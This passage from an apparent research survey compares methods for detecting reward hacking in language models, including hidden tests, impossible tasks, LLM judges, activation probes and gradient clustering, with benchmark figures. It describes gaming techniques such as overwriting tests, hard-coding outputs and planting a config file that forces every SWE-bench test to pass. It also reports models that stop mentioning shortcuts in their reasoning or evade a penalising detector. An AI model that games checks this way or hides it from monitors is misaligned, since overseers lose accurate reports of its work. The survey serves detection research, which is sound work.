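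Wong and colleagues also showed in an experiment why passing a counterfactual test does not prove honesty. They checked each coding response against the real tests and excluded from training any response that passed only the tests it had written itself. Gaming still took over in four of ten runs. The filter had let through failed attempts at the exploit, as well as responses that overwrote the tests but also contained a correct solution. Rewarding those correct solutions also rewarded overwriting the tests.

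Cost limits the use of twins. Each of these runs took only 8 to 12 hours on one high-end processor, but a second full run of a large commercial model is expensive. Wang and colleagues also trained loophole-free models for their TRACE experiments, but did not expect developers to have a separate honest model in practice. A developer who knows how to close the loophole would normally just train on the closed version. Twins are therefore most useful in research, where researchers can use them to measure how much honest performance a monitor or penalty preserves.

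### Tests the model has not seen

Hidden tests are an easier alteration to make and require less knowledge of the exploit. The designer withholds some test cases, lets the model work with the rest, and then runs the finished solution on all of them. A program that stores the expected outputs of the visible tests should fail on the hidden ones, so the designer does not need to guess which outputs it will store.

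*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) built 154 hard programming problems this way and hid 30% of the tests for each, up to ten. The agent could read and edit the visible tests. A solution was suspect if it passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. The experiments covered the commercial coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Gemini CLI (Google), with the models that ran them in 2025.

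The published percentages correspond to nine suspect solutions across the three agents on the 145 problems whose tests matched their specifications. Two were clear cases of gaming. Three were heuristics, programs that handle many inputs without solving the general problem, for instance by returning 0 for every large input. The other four were honest attempts that each failed one hidden test.

The percentages also imply five clear cases of gaming, of which the hidden tests caught two and missed three. Two of the missed solutions had also failed some visible tests, so they were never treated as suspect. In the third, Gemini had edited the test script but submitted a correct program. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every test, partly because the hidden cases came from the same suite as the visible ones and had the same gaps. These counts are small, and the researchers did not review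 every solution that their detectors did not flag. Still, they found that hidden tests added very little to what a language-model judge already caught.

### Tasks on which any success is gaming

A designer can also make a task impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a test's expected output might change from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both outputs. The agent is instructed to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an honest agent scores zero and every pass is gaming.

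The design depends on the altered tasks being impossible. A language model wrote the alterations, and some were faulty. For tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the known correct solution and on one that changed nothing. They discarded the alteration if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check for LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles, because it has no standard solutions.

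GPT-5 gamed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Besides editing tests, some responses returned an object that compares as equal to anything, and others counted how often the test had called a function in order to return different results for the same input.

These rates measure a tendency to game, but a developer cannot use them to tell whether a particular pass on an ordinary task was honest. The transcripts also provide gamed responses with nearly certain labels. A developer can run a judge on these responses to measure $q_1$, the fraction of gamed responses the judge flags, which is needed to correct for the judge's errors.

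Another option is to leave the task solvable and plant an exploit that a program can recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with a collection of text games called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. The agent plays through an interface that includes a mock file system. In single-player games, the files may contain the solution, or source code with a bug. In Wordle, for example, the bug makes the game accept words that are too short and fill in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, the agent can find its opponent's private instructions, or a file whose contents the opponent will read on every turn. Ordinary code records when an agent uses one of these exploits, so no judge is necessary.

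Twelve models played 21 such games, in runs of three games each. On average they used a planted exploit in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for gpt-5.4 to 28.5% for grok-4.1-fast. Rates also varied widely by type of exploit. Grok-4.1-fast opened the hidden solution in 56.3% of runs and read the opponent's instructions in 25.7%, while the corresponding rates for glm-5.1 were 10% and 60%.

The code shows with certainty what the agent did, but it is weaker evidence of why. An agent may open a file out of something like curiosity, and the prompts in this comparison did not forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues reply that models often reasoned explicitly about breaking the rules, and that once a model had used an exploit, it nearly always used it again.

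They also acknowledge that their method assumes a clean base environment. If the original game has a bug that nobody planted, the detector does not count exploits of that bug. The method still assumes a clean baseline, but the baseline is now the task rather than the model. That may be an improvement, since people can inspect a game's code more easily than a model's habits.

### Alterations that do not name the exploit

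Some designs need only a rough idea of what the model might exploit. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, start from the suspicion that a judge may reward presentation, such as headings and bullet points, more than substance. They take a response and produce five versions with a different format but the same content, and five with rewritten content in the same format. Let $\Delta_f$ be the average fall in the judge's score when the format changes, and $\Delta_c$ the average fall when the content changes. The test flags a response if

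$$G = \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta_f + \Delta_c + \epsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In one of the paper's examples, a clear summary has $\Delta_f = 0.08$ and $\Delta_c = 0.15$, so $G$ is about 0.35. In another, a repetitive summary full of bullet points receives 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people. Its format sensitivity is 0.31 and its content sensitivity is −0.12, because rewriting the content raised its score. That makes $G$ about 1.6, although the paper describes $G$ as lying between 0 and 1. The response still looks suspicious, but the ratio becomes erratic when the two terms nearly cancel.

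For agents in simulated worlds, the equivalent of a format change is a small change to the physics. If a high reward vanishes after such a change, the agent was probably exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

Experts labelled 2,156 episodes in these simulated worlds. Of the episodes the system flagged, 78.4% were gamed, and it caught 81.7% of the gamed ones. For language models, with 1,200 labelled cases, these figures were 74.2% and 78.6%. About 17% of the responses were gamed, and the false alarm rate was 6.2%. If only 2% of responses were gamed, about one flag in five would be correct at the same error rates.

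The alterations have to work as intended. Akter and colleagues check automatically that an altered response keeps its meaning, and human reviewers agreed for 87% of a sample. When format changes failed the automatic check, the false alarm rate rose to 18.3%. The content changes raise a harder problem because many are paraphrases. A good paraphrase preserves the substance, so the judge's reaction to it is weak evidence of how much substance affects the score.

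The method also needs human labels to set its threshold. A companion detector in the same system checks whether judge scores are drifting away from human scores by comparing them with an early calibration period, so the full system still depends on a baseline.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) change how examples are found without altering the task. They train one model, the Hacker, to produce gamed responses instead of looking for responses that are certainly clean. A second network, the Auditor, learns to recognise the gamed responses from the reward model's internal state, and the Hacker gets a higher reward when it fools the Auditor. Afterwards, during ordinary training, the Auditor reduces the reward of any response it classifies as exploitative.

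Some high-reward responses from the Hacker are simply good, so the method has to discard them before the Auditor learns from the rest. It uses a preferred response and a rejected one to the same prompt. For each Hacker response it computes

$$S = (1 - C)\,G,$$

where $G$ here is how far the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's, measured in units of the gap between preferred and rejected. $C$ measures how closely the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, inside the reward model. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses earn 1, 2 and 4. Then $G$ is 2. If $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 1.6 and the response is a strong candidate for gaming. If $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is only 0.2.

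The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gamed 56.9% of coding tasks after ordinary training and 18.4% after training with the Auditor. The share of its programs that were correct on hidden tests was slightly higher with the Auditor, at 38.4% compared with 37.1%. Sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) was 34.1% before training, 67.6% after ordinary training, and 36.4% after training with the Auditor. The Auditor therefore prevented nearly all the sycophancy that ordinary training would have added.

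The method still needs good examples. The Auditor learns to recognize genuine quality from the preferred responses, which Beigi and colleagues first checked against independent measures of correctness. If people had preferred padded answers, the direction from rejected to preferred would partly represent padding. $C$ would then be high for padded responses from the Hacker, and the filter would tend to discard the examples the Auditor most needs.

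### Objections and replies

Critics can object that a designer must suspect a loophole before closing it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a flaw in SWE-bench that shows how easy it is to miss one. The benchmark restores the official test files before grading a solution but does not remove files the agent has created. An agent can therefore add a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every reported result to a pass. Hidden tests would not reveal this exploit, since the file changes their results too.

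Defenders can reply that an alteration may cover a whole class of exploits. Hidden tests catch hard-coding of any visible case, format changes catch reliance on many kinds of presentation, and the Hacker can find unlisted flaws in a reward model. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose the class. A Hacker that attacks a reward model will not discover that an unrelated test runner relies on the wrong file.

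An altered task may also be harder for agents that aren't gaming it. Some honest programs failed hidden tests because they had missed an edge case. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests from the agents, successful gaming on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but performance on the original, solvable tasks fell too. Honest agents, like human programmers, use tests to find their mistakes. A developer who saw only the drop on the solvable tasks might attribute it to gaming.

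The remedy is to make a second alteration that is equally disruptive but leaves the loophole open. Suppose 100 solutions pass the original task, 85 pass after a harmless change such as renaming variables, and 40 pass after a change that closes the loophole. Disruption alone accounts for 15 of the 60 losses, leaving 45 that plausibly depended on the loophole. This comparison doesn't require a clean model, but the two changes must be similarly disruptive, which is hard to guarantee when the loophole is the model's access to the tests.

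The last objection is that rates measured on impossible tasks and planted exploits may not match those on real tasks. *EvilGenie* allows a direct comparison, because nine of its problems turned out to have tests that reject some valid answers. Codex hard-coded test cases on four of those nine problems and on one of the other 145. When a model cannot pass honestly, gaming is its only way to pass, so a benchmark made entirely of impossible tasks will probably overstate the rate on other tasks. Roth and colleagues found a milder version of this effect, with most of the models they tested using planted exploits more often as the games became harder.

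Instructions also change the rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 gamed 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, permission to flag a task for human attention and quit reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. Some of the gaming under looser prompts may reflect confusion about which instruction takes priority, since the loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests.

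One defense of these benchmarks is that they measure a tendency under fixed conditions, which is enough to compare models or test a monitor. This is reasonable for testing monitors, where certainty about the labels matters more than realistic rates. It is weaker for comparing models, because the ranking of grok-4.1-fast and glm-5.1 reversed from one planted exploit to another. Neither kind of benchmark can replace a counterfactual test on a training run's own tasks for estimating the share of gaming in that run. Designing such a test requires a good idea of where the tasks' loopholes are.

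## The view that each response can be judged on its own

Recognising an exploit after a model has used it is often easier than suspecting the loophole in advance, as the designer of a counterfactual test must. For example, an agent might add a configuration file that changes every test result to a pass. A reviewer who had never imagined this exploit could still tell, on seeing the file among the agent's edits, that it does nothing to fix the bug.

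Whether a response games the specification doesn't depend on how the model used to behave. A model that overwrites a test hasn't solved the problem, whether it does this in 1% of its responses or 60%, and whether it started at step 300 or before training. A judge can therefore assess a single response even if only the developer has the model's earlier checkpoints.

### What a judge receives and returns

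A judge usually receives one transcript, with the task, the model's written reasoning if the developer has kept it, every tool call with its result, and the final answer. The judge's instructions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* are typical, and they don't refer to an earlier model. The judge states the task in one sentence, describes what the answer actually does, notes anything concerning, weighs the evidence for and against a problem, and then gives a score from 1 (clean) to 10 (definite misbehaviour).

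*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which the judge returns its reasoning and a probability from 0 to 100 that the response is gamed. The judge's only information about the grader's behaviour and the state of the files comes from the transcript, which can be insufficient. For example, judges did badly on the maths grader that accepted any negative number, though someone who knew about the flaw could easily have spotted the gaming.

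### Accuracy across sources and models

RH-Detect converts eleven public datasets to a common format. Quan and colleagues tested six inexpensive language models as judges on 5,021 responses from six of these datasets, without training the models for the task.

| Judge | AUC, all responses together | AUC within each dataset, averaged | Honest responses scored above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% |
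| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets) | 0.960 | 0.938 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% |

The averages within datasets are more useful than the overall figure for someone monitoring a single training run, because a judge can score higher overall by telling obviously gamed responses in one dataset from obviously honest ones in another. The two figures are close for the best judges, so the high scores are mostly not an artefact of mixing datasets. Larger models might well do better.

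Two of the six datasets consist of long runs in which an agent uses tools. One is the Patronus benchmark, a set of 517 coding trajectories with simulated tools. The other is MALT, published by the evaluation organisation METR in 2025, which contains agents' runs on software and research tasks, including some where the agents misbehaved unprompted and some where METR had prompted them to misbehave. Quan and colleagues took 286 MALT runs that reviewers had labelled with behaviours such as hard-coding a solution or bypassing a constraint, and matched them with 286 labelled normal.

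Of the judges tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four. Most of the loss came from missed gaming, as the share of gamed responses they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues caution that the two groups of datasets differ in length, task, type of exploit and labelling method, so the long transcripts may not be the cause. One small judge with separate results for each dataset had an AUC of 0.88 on MALT and 0.72 on the Patronus benchmark.

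The gap may also be larger than it looks, because the researchers excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens. Their counts imply that all 153 excluded transcripts came from MALT and made up more than a quarter of its runs. Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks can easily produce transcripts that long.

One way to handle long transcripts is to have a model pick out the most suspicious excerpts and then judge only those. In an experiment on 800 responses, this lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC slightly, from 0.977 to 0.958. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano picked the excerpts, Qwen's AUC fell to 0.879.

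### How much depends on written reasoning

Models often discuss an exploit in their reasoning before using it, which makes the judge's job easier. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Terminal Wrench*. They collected 331 command-line tasks whose graders an agent can fool, and told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass without doing the tasks as intended. The models produced 3,632 gamed runs, most commonly with solutions that passed every test but contained no real logic.

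GPT-5.4 then judged three versions of each gamed run: the complete run, one with the reasoning rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, and one with only the actions and their results. For comparison, it judged 2,352 passing runs by agents without the added instruction.

| Version of the gamed runs | AUC | Gamed runs caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 82% |
| Mentions of hacking removed | 0.95 | 62% |
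| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

As AUC falls from 0.97 to 0.92, the share of gaming that would trigger an alarm almost halves. AUC understates this loss because it averages over every possible threshold, including many with far more false alarms than a developer would accept. The loss also varies by model. With actions alone, AUC was 0.95 for GPT-5.4's exploits and 0.88 for Gemini's.

Two features of the design make these figures hard to apply to a real training run. Agents instructed to hack will tend to write about hacking, so their complete transcripts may be more revealing than those of a model that found the exploit by itself. The comparison runs also have the same average score in all three tests, which suggests that their reasoning was left in each time. A developer without access to reasoning would have to judge honest runs without it too, which could raise or lower those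 runs' scores.

Some of the comparison runs may also have been gamed. With complete transcripts, 82% of the gamed runs scored above the threshold. Since no score can exceed 1, the other 18% must have averaged at least 0.76 for the overall average to reach the reported 0.96. The threshold was therefore at least 0.76, and about one in twenty of the comparison runs scored that high or higher. Some of these could be honest work that looks odd. But all of them are passes on tasks with known loopholes, and Bercovich and colleagues don't describe checking them for unprompted gaming. If some were gamed, the judge is better than the table suggests, because correct flags were counted as false alarms.

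Other experiments found that access to the model's reasoning matters less. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, hiding the reasoning made no difference to two of three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In the RH-Detect experiments, removing it lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised that of a much smaller Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849. The explanations in the reasoning may have persuaded or distracted the smaller judge.

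Training can also change how often a model mentions its exploits. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

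According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this was a small run separate from any production model, and the 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, solution features associated with gaming became 26% more common. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

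Suppose that 100 responses in a sample were gamed at the start of such a run and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% figure. At the reported shares, admitted gaming would fall from about 89 responses to 80, while silent gaming would rise from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the admissions would see gaming fall by 10%, when it had actually grown by about a quarter.

This affects judges as well as keyword counts. If a judge catches silent gaming less often than other gaming, then $q_1$, the fraction of gamed responses it flags, falls as training proceeds. Correcting for the judge's errors then underestimates the gaming share unless someone remeasures $q_1$ on newly labeled responses.

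### Probes and the source of their labels

Some detectors read the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token, instead of its written reasoning. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a score. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built several probes for Qwen3-8B, an open model that worked on programming problems over up to three turns. One version computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the eight highest results, so a few suspicious lines can raise the score of a long response.

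The model computes its activations anyway, so this probe added only about 3 milliseconds per response. When the researchers compared responses to the same problem, the probe's AUC was 0.987 on problems it had not seen in training. Adding other readings of the activations and simple features of the final files raised the AUC to 0.997. Qwen3-8B itself, when prompted as a judge, reached only 0.785.

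A probe learns from examples labelled as gamed or honest, so its accuracy depends on where the labels come from. Jiang and colleagues point out that Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, for an earlier probe, labelled each response by whether a hacking variant or a control model wrote it. This method treats everything the control model wrote as honest, which again assumes a clean baseline.

Jiang and colleagues labelled individual responses instead. They gave GPT-5.4 the problem, the original and final tests, the final code and the results of running it, including on twelve hidden test cases. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as altered tests or hard-coded outputs. The probe in effect uses less compute to approximate a judge that had better information. A person who checked 305 of the labels, with help from a language model, agreed with 97% of them, and a second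 judge model's labels mostly matched too.

The labels distinguish an attempted shortcut from a successful exploit. An agent that deletes one failing test may still fail another, in which case it has attempted a shortcut but has not gamed the score in the strict sense. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors on all attempts and others only on successes, meaning shortcuts that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, the detectors trained on attempts identified attempts well, and the probes among them had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.998. The detectors trained on successes had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 on the same task.

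An AUC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because it means the detector usually rated attempts as less suspicious than honest work. The likely reason is that the honest training examples were contaminated with failed attempts. Only 333 of the 2,478 attempts in this part of the test data succeeded. If the training data were similar, labelling by success put most attempts among the honest examples, and a detector could learn that deleting tests is a sign of honesty. The gap was much smaller on problems with read-only tests, and 80% of the successes came from three problems, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

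Careful labelling can also leave contamination behind. At first, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge only responses that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and treated the rest as honest. An audit then found failed gaming attempts among the responses treated as honest. Judging every response in the affected groups added 8,413 attempts, about a quarter of the final total.

The right label depends on what the monitor is for. If it is used to estimate the gaming share, it should count only successful attempts, because only those inflate the score. If it is used for early warning, it should also count failed attempts, since a model that tries to delete tests may soon find a way that works.

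Probes can also fail on exploits that were missing from their training data. When Jiang and colleagues left whole kinds of shortcut out of training, their detectors identified unfamiliar shortcuts in the solution file with an AUC of 0.99, but their AUC on test tampering was only 0.76 to 0.82. In a different coding environment, one probe kept an AUC of 0.92, while the version that averages the eight highest results fell to 0.63. The training examples came from prompts that explicitly permitted shortcuts; under a neutral prompt, the model took them in 0.9% of responses.

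Judges fine-tuned on labelled examples have the same weakness. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their datasets, and its AUC on new examples from those datasets was 0.997. When they held out one dataset at a time and tested on it, AUC averaged 0.895, compared with 0.859 before fine-tuning. On School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks whose prompts state an exploitable grading rule, fine-tuning on the other datasets lowered AUC from 0.87 to 0.73.

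A detector can stop working during training if its score feeds into the reward. Jiang and colleagues penalised a model using a detector based on word frequencies. Over 240 steps, the detector's AUC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. By then the model was writing shortcuts with few comments, and the detector scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. A probe that was not used in the penalty still flagged 96% of them. As in the Google run, the visible signs of gaming had nearly disappeared, but the model was still gaming in 46% of its passing solutions.

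### How the threshold brings back a baseline

A judge still needs a threshold, and the same threshold doesn't suit every judge. At a threshold of 50, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2% of the honest responses in the RH-Detect tests, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35%. Developers who want a known false alarm rate therefore have to calibrate each judge on responses they believe are honest.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* calibrates its judges with a baseline from before reinforcement learning. The study compares gpt-oss-20b with versions of it that were further trained to follow written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. Reinforcement learning in coding environments with loopholes then taught all of these models to game. The baseline consists of earlier episodes in which the models passed ordinary, solvable tasks, 187 from LiveCodeBench and 596 from SWE-bench. Each judge's threshold was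 the score that gave 2% false alarms on these episodes.

The 2% limit allows about four episodes above the threshold in the smaller set and twelve in the larger. Suppose that 24 of the 596 passes (4%) were gamed and that the judge gave them the highest scores. If scores could take any value, the judge would later catch about half of similar gaming, by the rule $G \approx \tau/g$. If 10% were gamed, it would catch about a fifth.

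A ten-point scale can make the failure more abrupt. If all 24 gamed passes score 10, flagging only the tens already gives an apparent false alarm rate of 4%, which is over the limit. The only threshold within the limit is one that flags nothing, so the calibration would discard the judge's verdicts even if the judge had recognised every gamed response.

A few of the passes may have been gamed, since the starting models already gamed the impossible versions of the SWE-bench tasks. For gpt-oss-20b, the later training raised that rate only slightly. But the calibration tasks had honest solutions, so gaming was less likely, and the share of gamed passes could be close to zero. The study doesn't report checking whether any were gamed.

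Its conclusion about the judges is fairly safe even if the calibration set was contaminated, because it is a comparison. On LiveCodeBench, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 without access to reasoning caught 86% of the gaming by gpt-oss-20b and 61% of the gaming by the rule-trained models. The same threshold applied to both groups, so contamination could lower both figures but would not easily produce the gap between them.

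On SWE-bench, all three judges caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' gaming than of the other models'. The gap nearly disappeared on the 70 tasks that every model had gamed, so it came mostly from differences in which tasks the models gamed. An estimate of one model's gaming share may therefore be wrong if it uses a value of $q_1$ measured on another model's exploits, even with the same judge and benchmark.

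Calibration on ordinary passes takes less work to repair than most contaminated baselines, because only the highest-scoring episodes determine the threshold. A person could read the 30 highest-scoring of the 596 passes, remove the gamed ones and recalculate the threshold, repeating this until all the remaining episodes above it are honest. Gamed passes with low scores hardly affect the threshold, and the judge would miss gaming of that kind anyway. If the person removed every high-scoring pass without reading it, unusual honest work would trigger alarms. They also have to understand the tasks well enough to recognise gaming, because any gamed pass they mistake for honest work will keep the threshold too high.

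## The view that responses and runs should be compared with one another

Developers usually set a judge's threshold using responses they believe are honest. Researchers who favour comparison try to avoid relying on that belief. Their strongest argument is that no sample has to be clean, as long as gamed and honest responses differ in some visible way and the proportion of gamed responses varies between samples.

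Suppose 30% of the responses in run A are gamed and 60% in run B. In both runs, 80% of gamed responses open the grader's source code, and so do 2% of honest ones. A reviewer would then see this action in 25% of run A's responses and 49% of run B's. The gap points to the right behaviour even though neither run is close to clean. As with alarms that depend on change, the gap is the difference in gaming shares multiplied by the difference in how often gamed and honest responses show the behaviour, but here the comparison is with another run instead of the starting model. This helps when a model already uses an exploit at the start of training. Its gaming share may be the same at step zero and step 500, but a run with a different model, training recipe or set of tasks may well have a different share.

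The comparison assumes that honest responses look alike in both runs. Two models may use different tools for reasons unrelated to gaming, which also produces gaps. A gap also does not show which behaviour is gamed. A reviewer who knew nothing about the task might conclude that run A was neglecting a useful step. Someone has to inspect examples to decide, and comparison methods differ considerably in how much inspection they require.

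### Sorting one run's responses into clusters

A developer with only one run can compare its responses with each other. GRIFT, the gradient-fingerprint detector that Wang and colleagues tested against TRACE, does this without a reference sample. It computes the gradient for each response, meaning the small changes to the model's parameters that would make that response more probable. Training normally uses the gradient to update the model, but GRIFT uses it to describe the response. The hypothesis is that a derivation the model relied on will have a different gradient from one it added to justify a leaked answer, even if both look equally plausible.

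The full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so GRIFT first shrinks it. It compares each layer's internal representation of the responses with the previous layer's and keeps the five layers where the two differ most, on the theory that these layers contribute most to the model's computation. It then adds adapters, small sets of extra parameters, to those layers and computes the gradient for the adapters alone. Finally, it multiplies this gradient by a fixed random matrix, which reduces it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between responses, and scales the result to length one to get the response's fingerprint.

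A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. It places two centres among them and assigns each fingerprint to the nearer one. Nothing in the algorithm indicates which cluster is gamed, so an expert reads the 16 responses closest to each centre. The cluster with more honest-looking examples becomes the honest one. In the experiments GPT-5.3 stood in for the expert, without knowing what the loophole was. If $d_G$ and $d_H$ are a response's squared distances to the gamed and honest centres, its score is

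$$S = \frac{e^{-d_G}}{e^{-d_G} + e^{-d_H}},$$

which exceeds 0.5 when the response lies closer to the gamed centre.

GRIFT's F1 was around 80% on both code and multiple-choice logic questions, compared with about 60% for TRACE and about 10% and 40% for the judges. As with TRACE, a high share of gamed responses can inflate these scores. That share reached 81% in the code run. If F1 treats gamed responses as the positive class, a detector that flagged every response would score 90% there.

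The make-up of the clusters is easier to interpret. In counterfactual tests on code, 55% to 59% of the responses in the honest cluster were honest, compared with about 9% in the gamed cluster. GRIFT separated the two kinds of response quite well, but more than 40% of its honest cluster was gamed. GPT-5.3 had rated 94% to 100% of the examples it read from that cluster as honest. It still labelled the clusters correctly, because that only required identifying which one was more honest. A developer who trusted these ratings and used the honest cluster as a new baseline would have a badly contaminated baseline.

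Stricter selection gives a cleaner set. Wang and colleagues used GRIFT to choose maths responses for further training, and 88% of them passed a counterfactual test, compared with 71% of those chosen with TRACE. If a developer placed a monitor's threshold so that 5% of the chosen set scored above it, then by the rule $G \approx \tau/g$ the monitor would catch about 42% of gamed responses using the GRIFT set and about 17% using the TRACE set. Both figures assume that gamed responses score well above honest ones.

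Further training on the chosen responses also improved the models. On code, the share of test problems the model genuinely solved rose from 19.6% to 23.3%. A model never exposed to the loophole solved 36.5%, so training on the filtered data closed only part of the gap.

GRIFT needs no clean sample, but it needs 32 labelled responses at each checkpoint and access to the model's weights. The reported computing time is 2.8 minutes per response, or about 47 hours for 1,000 responses processed one after another. The sample must also contain both honest and gamed responses, because the naming rule always labels one cluster honest and the other gamed, even if all the responses are of one kind.

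### When gaming is already dominant

The table shows F1 in the maths experiments at four training steps, as the mix becomes lopsided. It compares GRIFT with the same clustering applied to the model's internal activations or to the text, and with a simple classifier trained on labelled activations.

| Training step | GRIFT | Clusters of activations | Clusters of text | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
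| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

By step 20, 92% of responses were gamed, and all three clustering methods had failed on this uneven split because k-means tends to form clusters of similar size. The classifier performed poorly throughout, but it was the only method that did not get worse.

Wang and colleagues reply that gaming usually emerges gradually and becomes dominant at a late stage, "when detection is less practically relevant". That is reasonable for a developer who has monitored the run from a clean start and can intervene early. But "late" refers to the amount of gaming rather than the length of the run, and the maths run reached the late stage at step 20.

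A run can also start close to that stage. Moya and colleagues began reinforcement learning from two fine-tuned checkpoints whose passing responses were already 56% and 61% gamed. After 20 rounds of training, with 320 sampled responses in each run, those shares had risen to 98% and more than 99%. In the run that started at 56%, the proportion of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, while the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%. A developer would have had very few responses to cluster before nearly all the passing ones were gamed.

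Late detection can also help a developer decide whether to release a finished model, return to an earlier checkpoint, or discard the run's data. A method that splits a mostly gamed sample into two similar-sized clusters would be dangerous at that point, because it could make about half the responses look honest when only 8% are.

### When clusters follow something else

Two clusters suit a sample with one kind of honest response and one exploit. In the logic experiments, the fingerprints formed roughly two groups at step 10 and three at step 25, and GRIFT's F1 fell from 83% at step 5 to 77% at step 25. Using more clusters can also lower F1, as it did on maths at step 10, where k-means scored 75% with two clusters and 63% with four.

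Clusters may also have almost nothing to do with gaming. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, originally hoped that a list of exploits would emerge from the data. They trained a small encoder network to represent each Terminal Wrench transcript as a point, clustered the points, had a language model name the clusters, and retrained the encoder with the names as extra labels. After three rounds they had four names. On a scale where random clusters score 0 and a perfect match with the true gaming labels scores 1, the clusters scored 0.054. They concluded that the names reflected the wording of the naming prompt more than the agents' behaviour.

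GRIFT's problem was easier in one respect, because its maths and code experiments each had a single planted loophole, whereas Terminal Wrench covers hundreds of tasks and many kinds of exploit. The largest differences between transcripts in Terminal Wrench may therefore come from the tasks.

The detector that eventually worked relies on labels rather than clustering. Belenky and colleagues gave the encoder three labels for each training transcript: whether it earned the reward, whether it did so through an exploit, and whether someone had told the agent to hack. They trained the encoder to place transcripts that shared more labels closer together, then trained a simple classifier to recognise exploits from those positions. On 442 test transcripts from tasks absent from the training data, the classifier caught 91% of gamed runs at a 5% false alarm rate. GPT-5.4 as a judge caught 71%, and the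 researchers estimate that it cost roughly 10,000 times as much per transcript.

This result is useful to a developer who already has labels, since the encoder is small enough to train on a laptop in 15 hours. But training required all three labels for each of 5,689 transcripts. The method also relies on a clean baseline again, because all successful runs by agents not told to hack are labeled honest. These ordinary passes may contain some unprompted gaming.

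The third label raises another concern, because every gamed transcript came from an agent that had been told to hack. The encoder could have learned to recognise the instruction's influence instead of the exploit. The test data include agents that received the instruction but didn't game. AUC was 0.947 with these agents among the honest examples and 0.965 without them, so this confusion seems to have been limited. The encoder's dependence on the agents' written reasoning was a bigger weakness. AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers removed the reasoning at test time, and a version trained without it reached only 0.76.

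### Showing a judge several transcripts at once

A language model can also make the comparison directly. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) used one this way in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, on the Patronus benchmark's 517 trajectories, of which 268 are gamed and 249 honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers reviewed the original set and rejected about a fifth of it. The exploits fall into 54 types, from deleted tests to code padded with pointless comments.

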